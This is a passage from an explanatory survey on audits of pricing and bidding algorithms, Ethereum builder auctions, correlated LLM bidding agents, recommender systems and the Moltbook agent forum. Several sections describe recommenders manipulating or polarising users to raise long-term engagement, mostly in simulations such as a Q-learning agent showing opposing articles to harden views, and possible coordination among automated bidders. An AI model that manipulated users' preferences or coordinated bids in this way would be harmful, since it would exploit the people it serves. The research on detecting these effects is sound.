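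The more serious weakness is that the auditor does not know the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues audited a Q-learning seller that had a cost of 0.10 and usually charged 0.60, when the competitive price was 0.50. Its estimated regret was about 0.012 when calculated with its true cost, but only about 0.003 with a cost of 0.30. An auditor that tolerated regret of up to 0.006 would fail the seller if it knew the true cost, but pass it if it considered a cost of 0.30 possible.

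Auctions have the same loophole, because regret depends on what the item is worth to the bidder. When two of Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders both bid 0.30, each has a regret of 0.30, because it could bid 0.35 and nearly double its profit. But if the item were worth only 0.40 to each of them, raising the bid would gain them nothing and their regret would be zero. The agency in the search example exploits this uncertainty about value when it bids as though its client valued a click at $2. Such a pretence is harder to keep up when bids vary. In the table above, no single value of the space is consistent with both the $0.30 and the $0.70 bids, and even the value that minimises regret leaves a regret of nearly nine cents per auction.

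### Evidence from live auctions

Before these audits, *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) measured regret in real bids to infer what advertisers were willing to pay for search advertising, without assuming that they bid perfectly. For each value that a click might have to an advertiser, the paper calculated how much regret the advertiser's bids would imply, which gave a set of possible pairs of value and regret. The method did not need random bids because it assumes that the data show what other bids would have brought.

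*Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) tested a similar approach on a large set of bids from Microsoft's BingAds. An advertiser's recent bids predicted its next ones well while conditions stayed the same, but predictions based only on past bids were very inaccurate when conditions changed. Assuming that advertisers learn to keep their regret low improved the predictions in those cases. Kolumbus and Nisan cite evidence of this kind to argue that real advertisers mostly behave like low-regret learners.

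That is mildly reassuring but does not rule out coordination. Nekipelov and co-authors used the weaker, best-in-hindsight measure of regret, under which the advertiser in the table has none. They also had to infer the advertisers' values from the same bids.

Very little other public evidence comes from live advertising auctions. Rawat attributes this to secrecy, since most auctions are proprietary. Decarolis and colleagues are not allowed to name the search engine they studied, or even say whether its auctions resembled the public data on Google's, and their records are more than 15 years old. No published case appears to show automated bidders in a live advertising auction learning by themselves to hold down their bids. Such learning may be rare, or the platforms may not have looked for it, or they may have looked and said nothing. The platforms have the records and a financial reason to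 check, and they can change the auction rules to see how bidders respond.

### Who sees the advertisement

The platform's own software also optimises, and outsiders have tested it by buying advertisements. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali and colleagues (2019) found that Facebook showed advertisements to skewed audiences even when the advertiser had asked for a broad one. Facebook chose what to show partly by predicting how relevant each advertisement would be to each user.

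To isolate the cause, the researchers ran pairs of advertisements at the same time and with the same target audience, changing only one feature between them. News events and rival advertisers affected both ads alike, so any difference in who saw them had to come from that feature. Changing only the budget altered the mix of men and women who saw the ad, because women cost more to reach. Changing only the picture altered it too. The researchers then made the pictures almost transparent, so that they looked blank to people but software could still read them. The skew remained, so Facebook's automatic reading of the picture caused it, not users' reactions.

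The skew was a side effect of predicting relevance, and nothing in these tests suggests that the system was steering towards it. It still led the Justice Department to sue Facebook's parent company, Meta, over housing advertisements in June 2022, and the two sides settled at once. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the wider audience the advertiser chose, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. It introduced the system in January 2023.

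## Ethereum block auctions: how strongly honest bidders already move together

Advertising platforms keep their bids secret, but anyone can download the bids from Ethereum's block auctions. Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Every twelve seconds one participant, the proposer, gets to add the next block of transactions. Most proposers sell the job of assembling the block to specialised firms called builders. A builder earns fees from the transactions it includes, and more if it orders them so that profitable trades go through. Its software offers part of this income to the proposer, who accepts the highest bid.

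Proposers sell about 90% of Ethereum blocks at auction (mike, 2026, *ePBS, distilled*). Intermediaries called relays collect the bids and publish them along with the bidders' identities. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these records in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* to measure how similar ordinary bidders' bids already are. Any screen for coordination needs a threshold above that level, or it will mostly flag innocent bidders.

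### What one bidder's record cannot show

Suppose two bidders' bids are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher bid. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages 2/3. If they always bid the same amount, it averages 1/2, so the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. But each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so an auditor who checks the bidders one at a time will find nothing wrong, however many auctions she examines.

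Xu and colleagues prove in general that if coordination leaves a bidder's own history statistically unchanged, a test that uses only that history will flag a coordinating bidder exactly as often as an innocent one. They argue that regret audits would not separate the two either, because bids with a lot of unexplained variation show regret even in an honest market.

The proof shows that such coordination is possible, not that anyone practises it. Coordination did change prices among the Nasdaq dealers and among the simulated sellers. The proof also does not apply to tests that compare a firm's bids with its rivals', such as the one that found a gap just above the winning bids for Japanese public contracts.

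In Bajari and Ye's (2003) method for comparing bidders, an analyst predicts each bid from all the cost information that every firm could see, then subtracts the prediction from the bid to get a residual. If the firms are competing, one firm's residuals should be unrelated to another's. The correlation between them ranges from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relation and +1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion.

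### Sixty agents bidding on the same orders

Bidders might move together without any agreement if their software is built on the same language model. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 models from 19 developers. They gave each model three prompts, which made 60 agents. All the agents bid in first-price auctions for the same invented orders. Each order had six features, including its size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders.

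Two sensible bidders will respond to a large or urgent order in similar ways, so the measured correlation depends on how well the analysis controls for differences between orders. With controls for only size and volatility, two agents built on the same model had an average correlation of +0.110, and agents built on different models had +0.023. With controls for all six features and their interactions, the figures fell to +0.053 and about zero.

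Those figures are for a temperature of 0.3. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The researchers ran 200 rounds at each of five temperatures, and the strictest analysis gave these correlations:

| Temperature | Agents built on one model | 95% interval | Agents built on different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
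| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

The link weakened at higher temperatures, which make the models' output more random, and a trend this strong would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could require a higher temperature, although the bids also became more erratic as temperature rose.

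The evidence for the link is weaker than the trend suggests. The interval excludes zero only at 0.3, and even there the correlation is 0.053, so one agent's residuals account for about 0.3% of the variation in the other's. The average also covers large differences between developers, from +0.17 to −0.05. Most of the models were small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so newer ones may behave differently.

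Forecasting experiments found much stronger correlations, even between different companies' models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro found that the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 yes-or-no questions about events were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Xu and colleagues suggest that competent forecasters make similar predictions because they all approach the truth, whereas bidding has no right answer.

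Part of the difference may arise because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error each time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on the analyst's choice of models and questions. The bidding experiment has the same problem, since allowing for more features of the orders halved the correlation.

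### Ordinary builders' bids

The market data cover 24 days and contain 77,684 bids by 39 builders in 5,408 auctions, about 3% of the auctions that took place. Public information could predict a little over half of the variation between bidders. Xu and colleagues subtracted this predictable part and correlated the residuals of each pair of builders.

To flag only 5% of ordinary pairs, a screen needs a threshold of about +0.91, calculated across all pairs. Some builders bid under several identities, so the researchers removed the pairs that public labels assigned to one operator, which lowered the threshold to +0.81. They then removed pairs that submitted their bids at the same moment, which lowered it to +0.50. This last step assumes that simultaneous bids come from shared equipment, so the true threshold is higher if some of those pairs were real competitors.

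Unrelated bidders will also show some correlation by chance, especially in a small sample. Xu and colleagues report that correlations of +0.50 to +0.81 are 20 to 32 times the threshold for ruling out chance, but that threshold assumes 20,000 auctions, nearly four times as many as they had. When they shuffled the actual records to break any real link between bidders, the threshold was about +0.09. The reported correlations are about 6 to 9 times that, still far more than sampling error can explain.

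Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. The researchers took 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions and compared small and large samples of those auctions. As the sample grew from 100 auctions to 3,000, the chance threshold for a single pair fell from +0.15 to +0.03, but the threshold for the real records only fell from +0.91 to +0.89. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of each pair's correlation, but it doesn't make high correlations rarer, because these bidders really do move together.

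One innocent reason builders' bids move together is that builders watch each other. The three largest relays publish a live stream of the highest bid, and mike explains that builders use it to decide what to bid next. Two programs with similar rules for responding to the stream will raise their bids together even if their owners have no agreement.

Builders also know things an outside analyst doesn't. Many transactions reach them privately, through traders who deal with only a few builders. In *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified 75 streams of transactions that went mainly to particular builders and supplied 71% of builders' trading-related revenue over two years. If two builders receive the same valuable transactions, both can afford to bid more, and an analyst who cannot see those transactions will find a correlation in their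 bids that she cannot explain. Bajari and Ye's test requires her to allow for everything the firms can all see about costs, which is more than the public record contains.

Xu and colleagues tried to remove such shared influences by subtracting the five strongest patterns common to the bidders. The threshold stayed above +0.8, while the correlations due to chance doubled, so the screen got worse.

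### The pairs that a screen would flag first

Five pairs of identities had correlations of up to +0.992 and hardly ever took the lead from each other. A screen for coordination would rank them highest, but each pair belonged to a single operator. Operators may lawfully bid under several names, and one used six. Shared control explains the correlations, as it did for the advertisers who used one marketing agency.

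The other pairs may not all be honest. Xu and colleagues call them "lawful-or-unattributed" because nobody has established that each of them was competing. If some were colluding, their correlations would have raised the threshold. *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) gives some reason to think that most are honest. It analysed builders' incentives in a model of the auction and concluded that builders do not collude, and that those with better access to private transactions come to dominate by competing. But it did not examine what these 39 builders did.

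A screen with a high threshold would miss coordination that falls below it. Xu and colleagues estimate that two builders with a correlation of +0.50 could cost proposers about 0.5% of their revenue, and five could cost them 4.6%. At the threshold of +0.91 for all pairs, the estimates are 0.9% and 10.6%.

The correlation between the language-model agents was far weaker than this, at +0.053. A screen with a threshold of +0.50 would not flag it, although a link that weak between two bidders would probably cost the seller very little.

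### Counting decision-makers

Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to tell conspiracies from lawful arrangements. This makes sense from the seller's point of view, because the seller loses the benefit of a rival bid when two bidders never compete, whether they have the same owner or a secret agreement.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a monopoly gives 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would make a market equally concentrated. The researchers applied the index to each bidder's share of the leading bids on a single day:

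| Method of counting | Bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| Grouped by known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Also grouped by similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

Grouping the identities by operator raised measured concentration by 247.5%, and adding the groups with similar bids brought the total rise to 324.5%. The market seemed to have about 15 equal competitors but had the equivalent of about four.

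The size of the rise partly reflects a naive starting point, because people who study Ethereum already group addresses by builder. Zhang and colleagues, for example, matched 102 addresses to 59 builders, one of which used nine addresses. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) counted the blocks that each named builder produced between January 2024 and April 2025. Its concentration index was 3,186 on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000, or about 0.32 on the scale in the table, and the top three builders had 85.9% of the market. Blocks produced differ from leading bids, but these figures suggest that specialists already knew how concentrated the market was. Counting would reveal more in a market where nobody has yet matched the bidders to their owners.

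Names can also make connected builders look independent. BuilderNet entered the market in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues found that its mix of transactions was nearly identical to that of Beaverbuild, one of the dominant builders. Beaverbuild had helped to launch BuilderNet with two other companies so that they could share transactions. An analyst has to judge whether to count BuilderNet as one decision-maker or several.

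### When owners are unknown

Without labels, an analyst has to infer shared ownership from the bids. Correlation did this fairly well. With a threshold of +0.80, it found 95.8% of the pairs known to share an operator and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the others. But only 24 of the 1,128 possible pairs among 48 builders were known to share an operator. If those rates held for all the pairs, the method would correctly flag 23 and wrongly flag about 60, though some of the 60 might share an operator that the labels missed.

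Grouping bidders by behaviour alone also gave unstable results. Depending on the settings, it raised measured concentration by 42% to 143%. At one setting it separated five identities belonging to a single operator and merged two operators with separate labels. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend grouping by behaviour only as a supplement to labels.

The labels are also incomplete. They covered 24 of the 48 builders on the day in question, and they depend on blocks that a builder has won, so a builder that always loses can never get one. Coverage was worse in the 24-day data, where only 9 of the 39 builders had labels, because that record sampled few auctions and rarely included the winning block. The 247.5% figure therefore describes one day in one market, and nobody has repeated the count.

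The auction data also provide no direct evidence about AI agents. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that block builders do not run language models, so the agents' correlations and the builders' thresholds come from unrelated systems. Labels identify who operates a bidder but not which model it uses, so two firms whose agents run on the same model would count as two decision-makers. Grouping by behaviour would not put them together either if their agents were as weakly correlated as those in the experiment.

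A gradual measure might suit them better than a yes-or-no grouping. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how many independent forecasters a group of agents is worth. The standard formula for N agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is

equivalent number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Agents built on one model had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. With the correlation of 0.053 from the bidding experiment, ten agents would be equivalent to nearly seven independent ones. But the formula behind these estimates describes how much a group gains from averaging its answers, and a seller receives the highest bid, not the average. Nobody seems to have derived a similar formula for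 auctions and tested it on real bids.

The data for such work may become scarcer. The Glamsterdam upgrade will build these auctions into Ethereum itself and let builders send bids directly to proposers. mike expects the auctions to stay open at first, but warns that builders who reveal less will have an advantage and that bids may become private. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) has scheduled the upgrade for a test network on 15 December 2026. Developers have not set a date for the live network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

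## Recommenders: following people's tastes or changing them

Pricing and bidding programs adjust mainly to one another, while a recommender adjusts to people, whose tastes may change in response to what it shows them. If it holds their attention better this year than last, it may have learned their tastes or changed them.

A company usually trains its recommender's predictive model on logs of what users saw and what they did next. The recommender shows the items with the highest predicted engagement first, and the company later retrains the model on users' responses to them. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter, now called X, published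 new code in January 2026. The platform still ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

A model like this is short-sighted because it is trained only to predict the user's next response. Some companies also use reinforcement learning, which can reward a system for engagement over a longer period. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites work on this by YouTube and Meta.

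A recommender can score better by predicting people more accurately or by making its audience easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender can do the second by changing users' interests or by driving some users away. Suppose a news site has 500 football fans, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and 500 readers with mixed tastes, whose clicks it predicts correctly 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If constant football stories drive away half of the mixed readers, accuracy rises to 80%, although the site predicts nobody's clicks any better. This could happen without any engineer intending it, and the higher accuracy would look like an improvement.

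### A test for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of whether a training method teaches a program to exploit its own effect on the future. In each round, the program can cooperate with its future self, which lowers its current score by half a point and raises its next score by one point. Training rewards only the current score, so the program should never cooperate.

Programs with ordinary training passed the test. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs a group of programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A program that cooperated in the last round scores higher in this one, so the selection tends to keep it. Q-learning programs sometimes failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, they kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, although their training gave future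 rewards no weight.

The researchers then simulated a news service in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article suited them. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers had built the influence on users into the simulation, so they tested only whether selection would increase it. When they compared recommenders of equal accuracy, selection increased the influence only if the recommenders were more than 60% accurate.

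The researchers also tried a remedy, moving each program to a different copy of the environment after every round so that another program would benefit from whatever it had changed. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

Krueger and colleagues did not test a real product, but companies select recommenders in a similar, slower way by comparing versions on live users and keeping the one that retains users best. Because of this selection, using a short-sighted model doesn't guarantee that the whole system will be short-sighted.

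### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that do count future engagement. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a strategy to increase their long-term engagement. Their definition compares the recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect anyone's preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real one is exploiting user tampering.

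Researchers trained a Q-learning program to recommend 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on research on polarisation, the simulation raised users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles each time they saw one from the other side, up to a maximum of 75%.

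The program learned to treat left-wing users in three stages. For about the first quarter of the session, it tested their tastes with centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended what the user already liked to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

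A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from the strong left user if the user's chance of clicking stayed the same. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise that chance to 75%, the recommender would get about one click from those eight and 16 or 17 from the other 22 articles, which would be left-wing.

Even so, a crude rule did about as well in the simulation. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The crude rule also polarised users by accident while it was choosing at random, so its similar result is weak evidence that tampering gained little. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not test a real product, and they describe their simulation as highly abstracted from an industrial recommender.

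### Estimating shifts before they happen

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before they release it. They train a model on old logs to predict these changes, then compare the predicted preferences with two benchmarks: the preferences users started with, and those they would have developed if shown random recommendations. The second benchmark approximates how preferences would change without a recommender.

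They tested the idea on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The table shows how well the recommended items suited these users, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
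| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best by the usual measure of engagement, but its items would have been worthless to the same users with their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' tastes, though less, so a change in tastes does not show that a system was planning ahead. The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30%. Estimates the researchers made from logs alone, without the true rules governing the simulated users, were less accurate but still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one.

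Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which the recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences, because some preferences made the simulated users' choices more predictable. They did not test a real product, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much this kind of manipulation happens in practice.

### Simulated viewers on YouTube

Researchers auditing live platforms have mostly tested whether recommenders push people towards extreme or divisive content. Critics had long suspected that YouTube's recommendations radicalised viewers. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using automated accounts that copied real people's viewing.

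The researchers chose 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, mostly from people who watched a lot of far-right videos. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed the recommendations, choosing either the top video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video.

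On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real person had chosen. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first 60. With 30 more far-right videos, it was about one standard deviation of the partisanship score larger. In a second experiment, accounts with far-right histories switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

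Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' own preferences mostly determine what they watch, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Their experiment is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not push these viewers towards more partisan videos than they would have chosen. But it provides little evidence about whether recommendations change people's tastes, because the automated accounts it used had no tastes to change. The real viewers had also been using YouTube for some time, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the preferences that the researchers treated as the viewers' own.

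### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all of them in random order, without knowing which list each tweet came from.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also left users feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted to see its political tweets less (−0.18). Internal tests at Twitter had nevertheless found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

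When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But almost all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Giving people what they ask for might therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided, though the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user.

The audit shows that the algorithm amplified some content beyond what users said they wanted, but not that anyone's tastes changed, because it captured only a single moment. The algorithm had also influenced whom people followed, so the chronological list is not a neutral baseline.

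### Changing real people's feeds

Randomised experiments are better suited to detecting changes in people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 American election campaign. After a week, people shown fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party rated that party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did. People shown more of these posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group did.

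In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a larger and longer experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, such as favouring posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding reliable news. Over six months, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

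In both experiments the researchers chose the new rankings, so the results show that feeds can change people's attitudes, but not that the platforms' own algorithms were doing so. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own algorithm by paying 4,965 American users in 2023 to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks.

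Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on their political views or the kinds of accounts they followed. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between the parties.

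The accounts people follow help explain why switching the algorithm on and off had such different effects. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those activists. A chronological feed keeps showing those activists' posts after the algorithm is switched off. The two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, since most people on the chronological feed had chosen it. But this is the clearest evidence from a live platform that a recommender changes the behaviour it later learns from. It does not show that the algorithm promoted conservative activists because doing so would make users more engaged later.

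*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar loop on a short-video platform. To get users to go to bed, the platform boosted videos of celebrities encouraging them to rest, which it did between 1 and 5 a.m. In a randomised comparison, the campaign instead raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for several weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. It learned this from their responses to the campaign and kept recommending similar videos.

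Luo and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of a taste that people already had. But users who had rarely seen celebrity videos might instead have developed a taste for them during the campaign. Either way, nobody designed the outcome, and the platform had wanted the opposite.

### The case for ordinary demand

The simplest reading of all these results is that recommenders just predict engagement, as their makers say. People engage with celebrities, entertainment and angry posts, so recommenders show them more of these. On this reading, there is no hidden goal, and any change in attitudes is a side effect of what people saw, like the skewed audiences for Facebook's housing advertisements.

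The evidence on polarisation mostly supports this view. Optimising a recommender for engagement favours making people more hostile only if hostile people engage more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, shares or likes when they raised or lowered people's exposure to hostile posts, and these posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. Stray and colleagues found that people on X spent slightly more time with the less polarising feeds. But both experiments could have missed small effects, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users can profit from an effect too small for a study of a thousand people to detect.

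Present evidence favors the ordinary explanation, but it has not faced a hard test. The audits mainly covered politics, which is a small part of what most people watch, and political loyalties are hard to shift. A recommender could probably increase someone's appetite for short clips or for one kind of video more easily, but these studies hardly measured such tastes. They also did not establish whether the platform rewarded its recommender for long-term engagement, the condition under which Kasirzadeh and Evans expect tampering.

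### What would tell them apart

Usage logs cannot show whether a recommender followed a person's tastes or changed them. If cycling videos went from 5% of a woman's viewing in January to 40% in June, she may have already liked cycling and been shown more of it, the recommender may have given her the taste, or she may have bought a bicycle. Kasirzadeh and Evans give a similar example of two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in the subject and the other because friends are in the photographs. Their logs are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics.

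Logs can also exaggerate a recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. If we count clicks, we attribute the visit to the hat's page to the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway.

A long-running control group would help show whether a recommender changes people's tastes. A platform could give a random group of new users a chronological or partly random feed for a year, then show them and everyone else the same selection of videos for a week. The two groups' choices should differ if the recommender had been changing tastes, and be much the same if it had only been predicting them. The users would have to be new because, as Gauthier and colleagues found, switching the algorithm off may not undo what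 it has already changed.

Repeated surveys could show whether people's stated preferences had moved in the same direction as their choices. They would need many participants, because people drop out. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last.

Even a clear change in tastes would not prove that the recommender was steering towards it, meaning that its behaviour is best predicted by a goal of producing that change. To test for steering, an analyst could look for recommendations that the system predicted would do badly. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the program spent about a quarter of each session on articles that users were unlikely to click on. A recommender that is merely exploring also shows people things they may not like, but it should do so less as it learns about them, and it should not single out the people whose tastes are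 easiest to change.

A platform could also adapt Krueger and colleagues' remedy as a test. Companies usually compare two versions of a recommender by giving each its own group of users. The platform could instead reassign users between the versions at random every day, so that both serve the people either one has changed. A version that did better only because it changed its users should then lose its lead, while one that predicts better should keep it. Habit could produce the same result as a change in tastes, so the platform would still need the surveys. No published study appears to have tried this on a live recommender.

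## Moltbook: apparent group behaviour among AI agents, and the people behind it

Moltbook is an online forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are meant only to watch. It opened in late January 2026. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had his AI agent create it. Most of its members used OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on a person's computer and lets a language model carry out tasks.

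Within days, some agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, with a "Church of Molt". Others posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts caused alarm, but also that some people appeared to be posing as agents. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) ran an emotion classifier over 232,000 early posts and found that anger was the leading emotion in only 63.

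Still, thousands of agents took up the same themes, which looked like group behaviour that nobody had designed. The similarity could instead have come from a common cause, such as shared training or instructions, or from people telling their agents what to write.

People could have written or directed the agents' posts. The security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, with records showing that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent they liked. An owner could also ask an agent to post. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that such requests could range from "post about whatever you want" to a finished text, but that comments came too fast for people to have written them all.

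Overall statistics do not separate AI agents' behaviour from people's. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* that about 185,000 Moltbook agents showed many of the same patterns as users of human forums, including very unequal levels of activity.

### Telling people from schedules

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate them by timing. OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes them at set intervals, and Moltbook's instructions at first told them to check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that a person who prompted it would break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. In this invented example, two agents each post six times in 20 hours:

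| | Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a schedule | 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Agent prompted by a person | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 18.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1.75 |

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents from the forum's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for calculating the ratio. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous (a ratio below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (a ratio above 1.0). The other 29.9% fell in between.

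Li chose round numbers as the cut-offs and had no agents with a known history to test them on. Li expected two other signs of human involvement to agree with the timing: promotional or task-like language in the posts, and the profile of the owner's Twitter account. Neither was significantly associated with it. Li concludes that the signals capture different aspects of human influence. That is possible, but it means that neither sign supports the timing method.

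### The shutdown as a check

Li's main evidence for the method therefore comes from an unplanned shutdown. The security breach forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and when it reopened on 3 February, owners had to log every agent in again. If the ratio identifies agents that people operate by hand, those agents should return at different times from the rest. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the human-operated agents came back first.

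But Li also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the three days after it, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents resuming before people did. Both figures could be right, since they cover different periods, but the two explanations contradict each other. The check is weak because it counts either order of return as a success.

The shutdown may also have distorted the ratio itself. Li discarded gaps of less than a second, but the description of the method doesn't mention adjusting for the time offline. An agent that posted every four hours for fourteen days, except for one gap of 44 hours, would have 73 four-hour gaps and a ratio of 1.02, so Li's method would count it as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Any agent that posted before the shutdown and soon after it would have a similar gap, which could account for much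 of the 87.7%. The shutdown may have lasted longer than 44 hours, because Li's exact times for its start and end are nearly 68 hours apart, and a longer gap would distort the ratio more.

### Irregular machines

An agent doesn't need a shutdown to look irregular. Li describes agents as waking on schedule and then deciding whether to post. If an agent posts at a random share p of its regular checks, the ratio works out as

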